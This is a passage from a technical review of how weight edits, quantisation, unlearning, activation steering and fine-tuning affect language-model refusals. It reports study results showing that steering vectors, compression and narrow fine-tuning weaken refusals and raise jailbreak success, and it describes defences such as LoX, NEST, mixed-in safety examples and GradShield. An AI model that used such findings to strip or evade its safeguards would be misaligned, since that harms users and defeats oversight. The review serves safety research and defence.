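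Nearly all these experiments use open models with 8 billion weights or fewer. They refute the claim that a good locality score means the rest of a model is unaffected, but they cannot provide a failure rate for gpt-oss-120b. Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handled ripple effects better. The design of a model also matters. With AlphaEdit, Suresh and Hariharan got 99.8% success on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B, possibly because Gemma rescales the output of its feed-forward blocks. In gpt-oss-120b, each feed-forward block consists of many "experts", only a few of which process each token, so an editor would have to find the right ones first.

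### Rounding and small weight noise

Quantising a model changes nearly every weight, but people who do it do not usually expect the model's behaviour to change, since each weight moves only slightly. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, their typical size is 0.29 of a grid step, which is about 10% of a typical weight when that weight is three steps in size. If the errors are also independent, each output of a weight matrix is typically off by about 10% too, however many weights contribute to it.

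Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also added random noise to all the weights as a comparison, because the purpose of the edit can't then explain a change in refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer according to two graders. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

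| Change | Perplexity | Harmful answers, HarmBench grader | Harmful answers, Llama Guard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Weights at 4 bits | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Weights and activations at 4 bits | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% |
| Weight noise, lowest level | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Weight noise, highest level | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% |

Rounding only the weights to 4 bits roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers but barely affected perplexity. The lowest level of noise raised perplexity more but reduced safety less. General damage therefore does not fully explain the loss of refusals, and someone who checked a compressed model only on ordinary text could easily miss that loss.

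Quantisation sometimes has little effect. After 100 steps of additional safety training, rounding the same model's weights to 4 bits raised the HarmBench figure only from 6.7% to 9.0%. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that 4-bit models could match the originals on various trustworthiness tests, while 3-bit models did much worse. The outcome seems to depend on the model, the rounding method and how strongly the model refused before rounding, so rounding gpt-oss-120b further than OpenAI did would require new measurements.

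### Unlearning as a claim of absence

Developers may also promise that a model no longer contains certain data, such as a patient's record or the text of a book. Unlearning is meant to remove such data from a model that has already been trained. A typical method trains the model to give the unwanted text a low probability, with a constraint that keeps its other answers close to the original ones.

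In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning survives compression. They applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned news articles or Harry Potter books, and measured how much of the material each model could still reproduce or answer questions about, before and after rounding the weights. When the method was also designed to preserve other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits had much less effect.

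One proposed explanation for why compression can reverse unlearning is that constraints on unlearning encourage small weight changes, which rounding can erase. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. On a 4-bit grid with steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.5, so the compressed model gets the same weight as it would without unlearning. An 8-bit grid over the same range has steps about 17 times as fine, so the two values remain distinct.

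This explanation is probably incomplete. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, moving each one by 0.02 will push about one in five across a rounding boundary, and those will change by the full 0.1. The average change is therefore still 0.02, but it is concentrated in fewer weights and mixed with much larger rounding errors.

Whatever the exact mechanism, the experiment shows that the unlearning methods suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. Rounding uses only the weights and adds no information about the forgotten text, so anything the rounded model could recall, apart from lucky guesses, must have been stored in the unlearned model too. A failed attempt at recovery would be weaker evidence that the knowledge had been erased, because another method might succeed.

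In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) aim to stop a model from continuing a given opening with memorised text, but do not claim that their edits remove the text from the model. OLMo-7B seemed to have memorised 6,831 passages when tested with teacher forcing, but it reproduced only 634 of them when it generated the continuation itself. After at most five small edits per passage, 24.5% of the 634 could still be recovered in at least one of 21 attempts with different ways of choosing words, compared with 32.0% for the closest earlier method. These figures may be slightly optimistic because 240 of the passages were also used to develop the method.

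Suppose a patient asks the clinic to remove their notes from its model. If the staff train the model to forget the notes, test it at 16 bits and then compress it to 4 bits for a smaller computer, the test no longer supports a claim that the notes are gone. They would do better to delete the adapter, which they kept separate, and train a new one on the remaining notes. The new adapter will not have learned from the deleted notes, whatever precision it runs at. This method can't remove what a model learned from its original training data, which is one reason some developers filter out unwanted material before training begins.

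## Experiments on activation steering

If the clinic only wants shorter summaries, it can add a steering vector to gpt-oss-120b's activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. Switching the vector off restores the original model exactly, as detaching an adapter does. While the vector is on, all later layers work on shifted activations, but OpenAI's scores are for the model without that shift.

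### Making and adding a vector

The usual method compares two sets of prompts. To make a brevity vector, Glass and colleagues used prompts that call for long answers, with and without an added request for a very brief one. They recorded the activations h at one token position and subtracted one average from the other:

v = (mean of h with the request) − (mean of h without it).

Suppose activations have only two entries. Two prompts with the request give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with a mean of (5, 2). The same prompts without it give (1, 1) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 1). The vector is the difference between the means, (3, 1). If a new prompt gives (2, 2), adding half the vector gives (3.5, 2.5), which the remaining layers use as their input.

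The first entry might represent brevity and the second something else that differed between the two sets, such as a formal tone. Averaging can't separate them, so the vector contains both. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used contrastive activation addition, a common version of the method that limits such unintended differences. The two prompts in each pair are identical except for the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

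The developer also has to choose the layers and token positions where the vector goes, and its strength α. Some methods set the strength separately for each token. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, did this with a vector that encourages answers in JSON, a standard data format. If u is the vector scaled to length one and z is the average reading along u when a prompt asks for JSON, the rule is

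h' = h + (z − h · u)u.

With z at 5, a token whose reading is 2 gets 3u added, and a token already at 5 gets nothing.

### Strength and fluency

A weak steering vector may have no noticeable effect, while a strong one can ruin the text. One likely reason is that most language models rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer processes them. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original activations and about a quarter as long, the original content keeps 1/√(1 + 0.25²), or 97%, of its size after rescaling. If the perpendicular vector is three times as long as the activations, the original content keeps only 1/√(1 + 3²), or 32%, and the later layers receive much less information about the prompt.

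Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, measured how steering strength affected harmfulness and coherence in Qwen3.5-27B, using a vector that made the model answer harmful requests. At strength 1, the model gave coherent harmful answers to 0.3% of the requests, and its answers averaged 94 out of 100 for coherence. At strength 2.5, the harmful share was 37.4%. At strength 5, it was zero, but average coherence had dropped to 4.3 and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the harmful share alone would have made the model look safe.

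### Uneven effects across inputs

Even at a sensible strength, steering works better on some inputs than on others. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that its effect varied widely between inputs and that some behaviours barely responded. On some inputs steering pushed the model the wrong way, and vectors often worked less well when the prompts changed. Li and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, in which Silva and colleagues found steering frequently ineffective and Wu and colleagues questioned whether it has any advantage over putting the instruction in the prompt.

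Averaging can hide disagreement between training examples. Suppose that switching from a long answer to a short one moves the activations by +1 along some axis for half the examples and by −0.8 for the other half. The mean is +0.1, so the method still produces a vector, but it points the wrong way for the second half.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated the activations of examples that showed the behaviour from those of examples that did not. A developer can check both properties before using a vector, because they depend only on the training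 activations.

Braun also made vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Rewording the training prompts is therefore unlikely to help with a behaviour that steers badly. Braun attributes the poor steering to the model not representing such behaviours along a single straight line. The experiments cover one model from 2023, so different behaviours may steer badly in newer models.

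### Refusals under harmless steering

Xiong and colleagues tested whether steering vectors with harmless purposes affect refusals. Their "compliance" vector was meant to stop models refusing harmless requests, and their JSON vector was meant only to change the output format. Both at least partly achieved their purpose.

| Measure | Gemma-7B-it | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
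| Harmless requests refused, no steering | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| Harmless requests refused, compliance vector | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Valid JSON, no steering | 69% | 61% | 63% |
| Valid JSON, JSON vector | 81% | 74% | 69% |

Both vectors also made all three models answer more of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. With the compliance vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 38.5%, while it answered only two more harmless requests in a hundred.

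A side effect on refusals isn't very surprising for a vector aimed at refusals, so the JSON vector is a better test. It raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%. It would also be a poor choice for the clinic's software, because 19% to 31% of the outputs, depending on the model, were still not valid JSON. Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees the format of every finished output without adding anything to the activations.

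Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request succeeded on 77% of requests to the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Xiong and colleagues tried two other attacks on only 50 requests each, so small differences in those results are uncertain. For example, a rise from 10% to 14% means the attack succeeded on two more requests.

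Steering changed the output probabilities most at the first few tokens of an answer, which fits the earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the opening words. If a vector makes the model more likely to start with a brace or with "Sure", the rest of the answer may continue from that opening.

Li and colleagues tested vectors for a wider range of traits, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first as written and then inside simple jailbreak templates. On the plain requests, steering typically changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, some vectors raised the rate by up to 57 points, and others lowered it by up to 50.

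A trait's name did not reliably predict the effect of steering with its vector. For instance, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models more resistant to jailbreaks. In the Qwen models, steering also changed how often they refused harmless requests. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased these refusals, while one for self-awareness reduced them. A developer who tested only whether the model had become more dangerous would miss the increase in refusals.

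### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between directions, a form of interference described earlier. A steering vector that points partly against r, the direction associated with refusal, should make refusals less likely. They calculated each vector's cosine with r and measured how steeply jailbreak success rose with the vector's strength. The correlation between cosine and steepness was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but 0.15 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

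These figures come from the jailbreak template with the clearest effect, and the reported p-values suggest that each model's correlation was computed from about nine vectors. Even so, correlations this strong in five models are hard to dismiss as chance.

If the overlap with r causes the harm, removing it should make the harm disappear. Li and colleagues subtracted the overlapping part from each vector,

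v' = v − (v · r)r,

and repeated the tests. In the five larger models, the average change in jailbreak success shrank by only about 15% to 25%. So the overlap is responsible for some of the harm, but most of the effect remained.

An invented example shows how a near-perfect correlation can go with such a small improvement. Suppose a vector's effect on jailbreaks is a + 4b, where a is its push against r and b is its push against another direction that also affects refusals. If a and b are equal in every vector, the effect is always 5a, and a predicts it perfectly. Removing a still leaves 4b, or 80% of the effect. Other researchers have found that refusals depend on several directions. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers could turn a push perpendicular to r into a push along it.

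In August 2026, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, by team members Li and Kasneci, reported a better repair. They used optimisation to find a different direction to remove from each vector, aiming to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping the intended effect of steering and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests. They tested vectors for three traits: corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across these traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak).

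| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 13% of the increase in Qwen2.5-7B, 45% in Qwen2.5-14B and 15% in the Llama model. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the increase in the Llama model and took both Qwen models below their unsteered rates. Removing the learned direction also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that the optimisation had not used. The corrected vectors had on average 105%, 88% and 113% of the original steering effect in the three models, in the order of the table. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most about 4 points, even on XSTest, whose harmless requests sound unsafe.

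Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes largely from a separable part of the steering vector. The repair is useful whether or not this is true, but it is weaker evidence for separability than it seems, because removing a direction from a vector can also give it an effect it did not have before. Suppose a vector's first entry produces the intended behaviour and its second pushes towards refusing. The vector (2, 0) has no effect on refusals, but removing its component along (0.71, −0.71) gives (1, 1), which pushes towards refusing. The optimisation could have found a correction of this kind, which would explain how the Qwen models became safer than they were without steering.

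In Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected vectors made five of the six kinds of jailbreak less successful at both strength 1 and strength −1. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a vector simply pushes behaviour in one direction, since reversing the vector should then reverse its effect.

Li and Kasneci describe the harmful part as "tightly entangled" with the intended effect and with appropriate refusals. When they removed the limits protecting both in one experiment on the Llama model, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the steered behaviour fell well below its level in the unsteered model. They chose the three traits because these respond well to steering, so a trait that responds badly might be harder to repair.

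### Vectors taken from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector can cause the same change in a model without that training. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code, then computed the average difference between the copy's activations and the original's on the same prompts. They added this vector to the original model's activations at strength 3. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set that received a coherent harmful answer.

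| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Vectors made the same way from copies trained on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so the result depends on the insecure examples and not just on the strength of the steering. The steered models were less likely than the fine-tuned ones to put unrequested code into their harmful answers.

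Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning. This ranking depends on their choice of strength 3, which adds three times the average change that fine-tuning caused. In the test of different strengths on Qwen3.5-27B described earlier, strength 1 produced almost no harmful answers. That test also used different settings, as its 12.8% at strength 3 differs from the 23.3% in the table. Another difference could favour fine-tuning, since it affects many more layers than the few the vector acts on.

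The experiment also doesn't measure what Betley and colleagues found, which was malicious answers to innocent questions. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, so the table mainly shows that the vectors weakened refusals.

The Gemma and Llama results are the most worrying for anyone who relies on a refusal test. After fine-tuning, both models gave slightly fewer harmful answers and would have passed such a test. But their activations had changed in a direction that weakened refusals when Cao and colleagues amplified it in the original models.

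### Fine-tuning a steered model

A developer might build steering into the weights before release, perhaps to make a model's answers briefer, and users might then fine-tune the result. Glass and colleagues tested whether the steering survives this in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. As explained earlier, a constant shift cannot be folded into the weight matrices, so they strengthened the brevity direction d in proportion to its existing size:

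W' = W + a ddᵀW.

If a is 0.5, for example, a matrix that writes 2 units along d would write 3, and one that writes nothing along d would still write nothing. The experiments also included separate versions of the models in which a weight edit suppressed refusals.

They then trained all the weights of the steered models further. The supervised training used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Roughly 0.1% of the answers, or about 260, were refusals. The reinforcement learning took its prompts from a different dataset, with another model scoring the answers, and used fewer steps and a learning rate ten times lower. Because of these differences, the results can't show which type of training better preserves the effects of steering, and Glass and colleagues do not rank them.

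The first table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Steered | Then supervised training | Then reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

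To compare behaviours, Glass and colleagues calculated how much of the steering effect was left after training:

preservation = (original − after training) / (original − steered).

A score of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means the model returned to its original behaviour. For refusals, the mean score was 0.31 after supervised training and 0.98 after reinforcement learning. The measure of brevity was the average answer length in tokens.

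| Model | Original | Steered | Then supervised | Score | Then reinforcement | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |

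For Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training, the calculation is

(169.8 − 70.2) / (169.8 − 85.1) = 99.6 / 84.7 = 1.18.

The score is above 1 because the answers became even shorter during training. For SOLAR it is

(126.5 − 128.2) / (126.5 − 72.1) = −1.7 / 54.4 = −0.03,

which means that its answers ended up slightly longer than before steering. A small denominator can make the score misleading. Qwen3-14B's answers were already brief, so steering shortened them by only 13.7 tokens, and regaining fewer than ten tokens cut the score to 0.29.

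The score also counts any change that training alone would have caused as an effect of steering. When Glass and colleagues gave the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B the same reinforcement learning, its answers shortened from 169.8 to 131.3 tokens. The steered version's answers ended at 77.4 tokens, which is 53.9 shorter than the unsteered version's, compared with a gap of 84.7 before training. By this measure, 64% of the effect survived, not 109%. They did not report a similar control for answer length after supervised training, so the 1.18 may partly reflect shorter answers in the training data.

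The edit to SOLAR apparently still suppressed some refusals after supervised training. In a control, the same training raised the unsteered model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the steered version reached only 62%. Without this control, the steered model's score of −0.04 would suggest that nothing was left of the edit.

Refusals returned even though the weight edit was still there. If E is the edit and U is the later change from fine-tuning, the fraction of the edit that training reversed is

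−(sum of the products of matching entries of U and E) / (sum of the squared entries of E).

If an edit changes two weights by (2, 0) and later training changes them by (−0.01, 1.5), the training has moved the weights a long way but reversed only 0.02/4, or 0.5%, of the edit. In the 20 training runs, the reversed fraction averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. Training affected the steered direction about 2.9 times as much as a random one, but the change was almost perpendicular to what the edit had removed, so it didn't restore the old weights.

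These measurements cover only the two main types of matrix that Glass and colleagues edited. They don't show how the refusals came back. Training might have changed other matrices, or the model might now signal refusal along a new direction. Applying the original steering again after fine-tuning would help distinguish these possibilities, but Glass and colleagues did not try it.

They suggest that steering fades when the training data contains examples that oppose it, as OpenOrca's refusals did. This is plausible, but they compared only two behaviours and did not vary the number of refusals in the data. SOLAR also lost all its brevity when trained on data with few examples that directly opposed it. A developer who wants steering to outlast fine-tuning has to test each model, or apply the vector at run time and recompute it after every round of training.

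### Vectors, probes and features on the next version

Recomputing a steering vector takes some work, so developers may prefer to reuse the old one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested this by taking vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning and swapping them between related models. In the base models, vectors from instruction-tuned or mathematical versions achieved between 28% and 74% of the gain that the base models got from their own vectors. A developer who reused a vector at the same strength would still get some effect, but a much smaller one.

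A learned map between two models' activations can also transfer steering vectors from one model to the other. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that steering a model towards a chosen language with transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

Researchers also want to reuse sparse autoencoders on new models. These networks reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can label a feature, such as "mentions a medicine", and watch when it is active. To test an autoencoder on a new model, they can replace the activations at one layer with the reconstructed ones and measure how well the model still predicts text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reviews several such tests. On the chat version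 of Mistral-7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. On a small Gemma model, the autoencoder trained on the base version reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

Feature labels can become wrong even when reconstruction remains good. In 2026, Galichin and colleagues found that features from base models were still relevant in chat models but activated in different patterns. If the "mentions a medicine" feature also started responding to food supplements, its label would be wrong, but the reconstruction might be as good as before.

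Tsatsos's own experiment tested probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. For each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, Tsatsos trained a probe to recognise unsafe requests. Tsatsos then applied it unchanged to the developer's chat version of the model and to a reasoning model made by training the base on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked almost as well as before, and sometimes better.

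AUC is the probability that a random unsafe request gets a higher score than a random safe one. Changes in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of 2,474 requests, which the probes had not trained on.

A rotation this large can have little effect on the AUC if the two groups' scores start far apart. For example, two bell curves of equal width with centres three standard deviations apart give an AUC of 0.983. If a 30-degree rotation shrinks that gap to 87% (cos 30°) of its original size, the AUC falls only to 0.967. In the reasoning models, the probes kept even more of the gap than the rotation alone would predict.

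Such a probe could still be unreliable as an alarm for the clinic, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while an alarm goes off above a fixed threshold. With the threshold halfway between the two centres, 6.7% of safe requests would set it off. If fine-tuning raised all the scores by half a standard deviation, the AUC would stay the same, but false alarms would rise to 15.9%. Tsatsos also gave the models plain text without the chat template that a deployed model uses, so the clinic would need to repeat the test with its own prompts.

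A probe reused on a later version of a model can also have the same faults as before. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, which suggests that they partly respond to alarming words. In a clinic, where patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses and poisons, such a probe could raise many false alarms on every version of the model.

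## Training methods meant to make behaviour last

The clinic would rather keep its model's refusals through fine-tuning than restore them later. Researchers have proposed many methods for this, which change how a developer trains the model before release, change the fine-tuning itself, or repair the weights afterwards.

Papers often claim that such a method makes safety robust but don't distinguish accidents from attacks. A method can reduce accidental loss, as when the clinic trains on harmless notes, and still fail against an opponent who wants to remove the refusals. An opponent who has downloaded the weights chooses the training procedure and can leave out any protection that acts during or after fine-tuning, so only protections already in the released weights can have an effect. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers runs the training itself, so it can apply protections to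 hostile customers too.

### Refusals that explain themselves

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, blame some of the fragility on stock phrases. They gave two safety-trained models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests and counted how often each five-word opening appeared in the answers. The most common opening began about 1% of the answers to harmless requests but over 20% of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

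They suspect that a model learns a stock refusal as an isolated habit, which later training can easily overwrite. To test how models learn it, they trained one model to answer every harmful request with a fixed refusal and another with a fixed, unrelated sentence. Each model learned its sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also used it on new harmful requests. A model therefore only needs to recognise that a request is harmful to learn a stock refusal.

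Their method, NEST, replaces the stock phrase in the training data with an explanation of why the particular request is harmful, which another model writes. The training loss is the usual one, so the only extra cost is generating the explanations. To measure how natural a response y of T tokens is, they use its perplexity under the original model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | request and earlier tokens) ).

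The perplexity is 2 if the original model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench before and after the second round of training. The middle column is for models trained on an instruction-tuned model's ordinary answers.

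| Model | Stock refusals | Ordinary answers | NEST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The NEST models ended up the safest, but they still answered most harmful requests, and much of their advantage existed before the further training. In Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points with NEST and by 26 with stock refusals. The share of Qwen's safe answers that survived was 58% with NEST, 50% with stock refusals and 68% with ordinary answers. In the other two models, NEST preserved the largest share.

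Within each setting, targets with higher perplexity tended to lose more safety (r between 0.49 and 0.67), but the correlation fell to 0.28 when Zhang and colleagues pooled all the settings. They do not claim that perplexity causes forgetting.

Choosing more natural answers for preference training worked less well. A Mistral model trained this way gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests, but to 71.3% after further training on harmless instructions. With the standard preference data, the rate rose from 0.1% to 75.4%. All these experiments used harmless data for the further training, so they test whether safe behaviour is lost by accident, not whether it survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

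### Extending the safety update

A developer can also strengthen a finished model without more training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the weight change Δ that safety training made to the base model and exaggerate its main directions:

W' = W_base + Δ + α Proj_k(Δ).

Proj_k(Δ) is the part of Δ that lies in its k strongest directions. The main experiment used k = 6 and α = 1.25, which made those directions 2.25 times as strong as they were originally.

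Suppose a model refuses as long as its position along some direction is above 0. Safety training put it at 1, and harmless fine-tuning moves it by −1.5, to −0.5, so it stops refusing. If the developer first moves it to 2.25, the same fine-tuning leaves it at 0.75 and it still refuses. Twice as much fine-tuning would take it to −0.75. The method therefore adds a margin, which enough further training can remove.

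Perin and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on five datasets. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. "Covert" data is designed to weaken refusals without containing openly harmful text. The last row shows the results of a different protection, which mixes refusal examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Protection | School maths | Dolly | Alpaca | Covert data | Openly harmful data |
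| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 | 52 | 32 | 84.3 | 63 |
| LoX | 0 | 7 | 9 | 42.3 | 9 |
| Safety examples | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 57 |

LoX reduced accuracy on the new task only slightly, from 37.1% to 36.5% in school maths. But its benefit varied with the model and the training. On Dolly, Perin and colleagues also trained for up to six passes at higher learning rates and compared the most helpful version of each model. In that comparison, LoX cut harmful answers from 60% to 33%, a smaller improvement than in the table. At the highest learning rate for school maths, it made no difference after one or six passes and made safety worse after two.

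The effect of LoX also depends on the original safety training. When Llama-2-7B had received only about a third as much safety training, LoX raised harmful answers after training on covert data from 69.3% to 81.3%. A Mistral model wrote nonsense at the usual setting of α, so Perin and colleagues reduced it to 0.5. At that setting, LoX lowered harmful answers after training on Alpaca only from 69% to 66%.

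To explain how LoX works, its developers mapped the rate of harmful answers across a two-dimensional slice of weight space. The original model was close to the edge of the safe region, and the extended model was further inside. The slice included the direction in which their own fine-tuning had moved the weights, so the map can't show how close the edge is in other directions, where fine-tuning on different data might lead. LoX has reduced accidental loss of safety in several tests and withstood fine-tuning on some small harmful datasets, but this is much weaker than resisting an attacker who can keep training.

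### Leaving knowledge out of the original training data

A model that refuses to explain something dangerous may still contain the information. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the original training data, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains less. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats. They reported that the filtered models resisted later training on such text for much longer than models whose safeguards were added after the original training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it.

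The developer has to decide what to filter before the most expensive stage of training. Filtering also does little about harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive messages. Of the methods here, filtering is aimed most directly at determined opponents, but it doesn't protect refusals, so the clinic's fine-tuning could still make a filtered model willing to answer harmful requests about anything it does know.

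### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest protection during fine-tuning is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. If they make up a fraction m of the examples, training in effect minimises

L = (1 − m) L_task + m L_safety.

With 5,000 notes and m at about 2.5%, the clinic would need roughly 125 safety examples. In the table above, this proportion preserved refusals better than LoX did when the fine-tuning data was harmless. When the data was openly harmful, a similar proportion reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 63% to 57%, because examples of compliance far outnumbered the refusals.

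Studies differ on how much adding safety examples reduces accuracy on the task being trained. In Perin and colleagues' experiment, accuracy in school maths fell by less than one percentage point. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it fell from 70.8% to 32.3% on the same dataset, also with a Llama-2-7B model. Their score for ordinary fine-tuning is nearly twice Perin and colleagues' score, so the two experiments must differ in more than the safety examples. The clinic could measure the effect on its own task by training with and without the safety examples.

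### Penalising risky updates

Another approach penalises the model for moving away from its original answers. Goel and colleagues adjust the penalty to the risk of each batch of training data:

L = (1 − β) L_task + β L_KL, with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) s.

L_KL is the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model's answers, and s is a risk score from 0 to 1. The score can come from another language model that grades the answers, or from a simple classifier applied to the original model's activations. If β ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty makes up 10% of the loss for a batch that looks harmless and 90% for one that looks clearly harmful.

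Five models were trained for 20 passes on 300 harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to 96% to 97% of test requests. A fixed penalty cut this to between 4% and 14%, and the adaptive penalty to between 2% and 9%, so most of the benefit came from having any penalty. The adaptive version helped more when the data taught a model to comply only after a trigger phrase. With the trigger present, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers was 92% after ordinary fine-tuning, 21% with the fixed penalty and 4% with the adaptive one.

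These are good results for a company that trains on data from customers it does not trust. They are less informative about the clinic, because its notes would get low risk scores and its training would therefore be close to ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty also compares the models' answers only on the training prompts. The clinic's prompts all ask for summaries, so the penalty would not directly control how the model answers a harmful request.

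### Filtering the fine-tuning data

A company can also remove the examples that do the most damage. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, estimate how far one training step on each example would push the model towards compliance. Their safety measure S is the model's score for starting its answer to a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot", minus its score for starting with "Sure". Leaving aside the optimizer's adjustments, a small step of size η on example x changes S by about

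−η ∇L(x) · ∇S,

so the product ∇L(x) · ∇S measures the example's harmfulness. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (3, −1), the product is 5, and a step of size 0.01 lowers S by 0.05.

The company fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests it. If the model fails, the company scores the examples, removes those with high scores and trains again from the original weights. It then tests the new model's safety and task performance, and adjusts the cutoff if either is too low. Scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data, which Hu and colleagues describe as a 25% overhead for four-pass training. But with the failed run and the retraining included, a contaminated dataset could need about nine passes' worth of computation instead of four.

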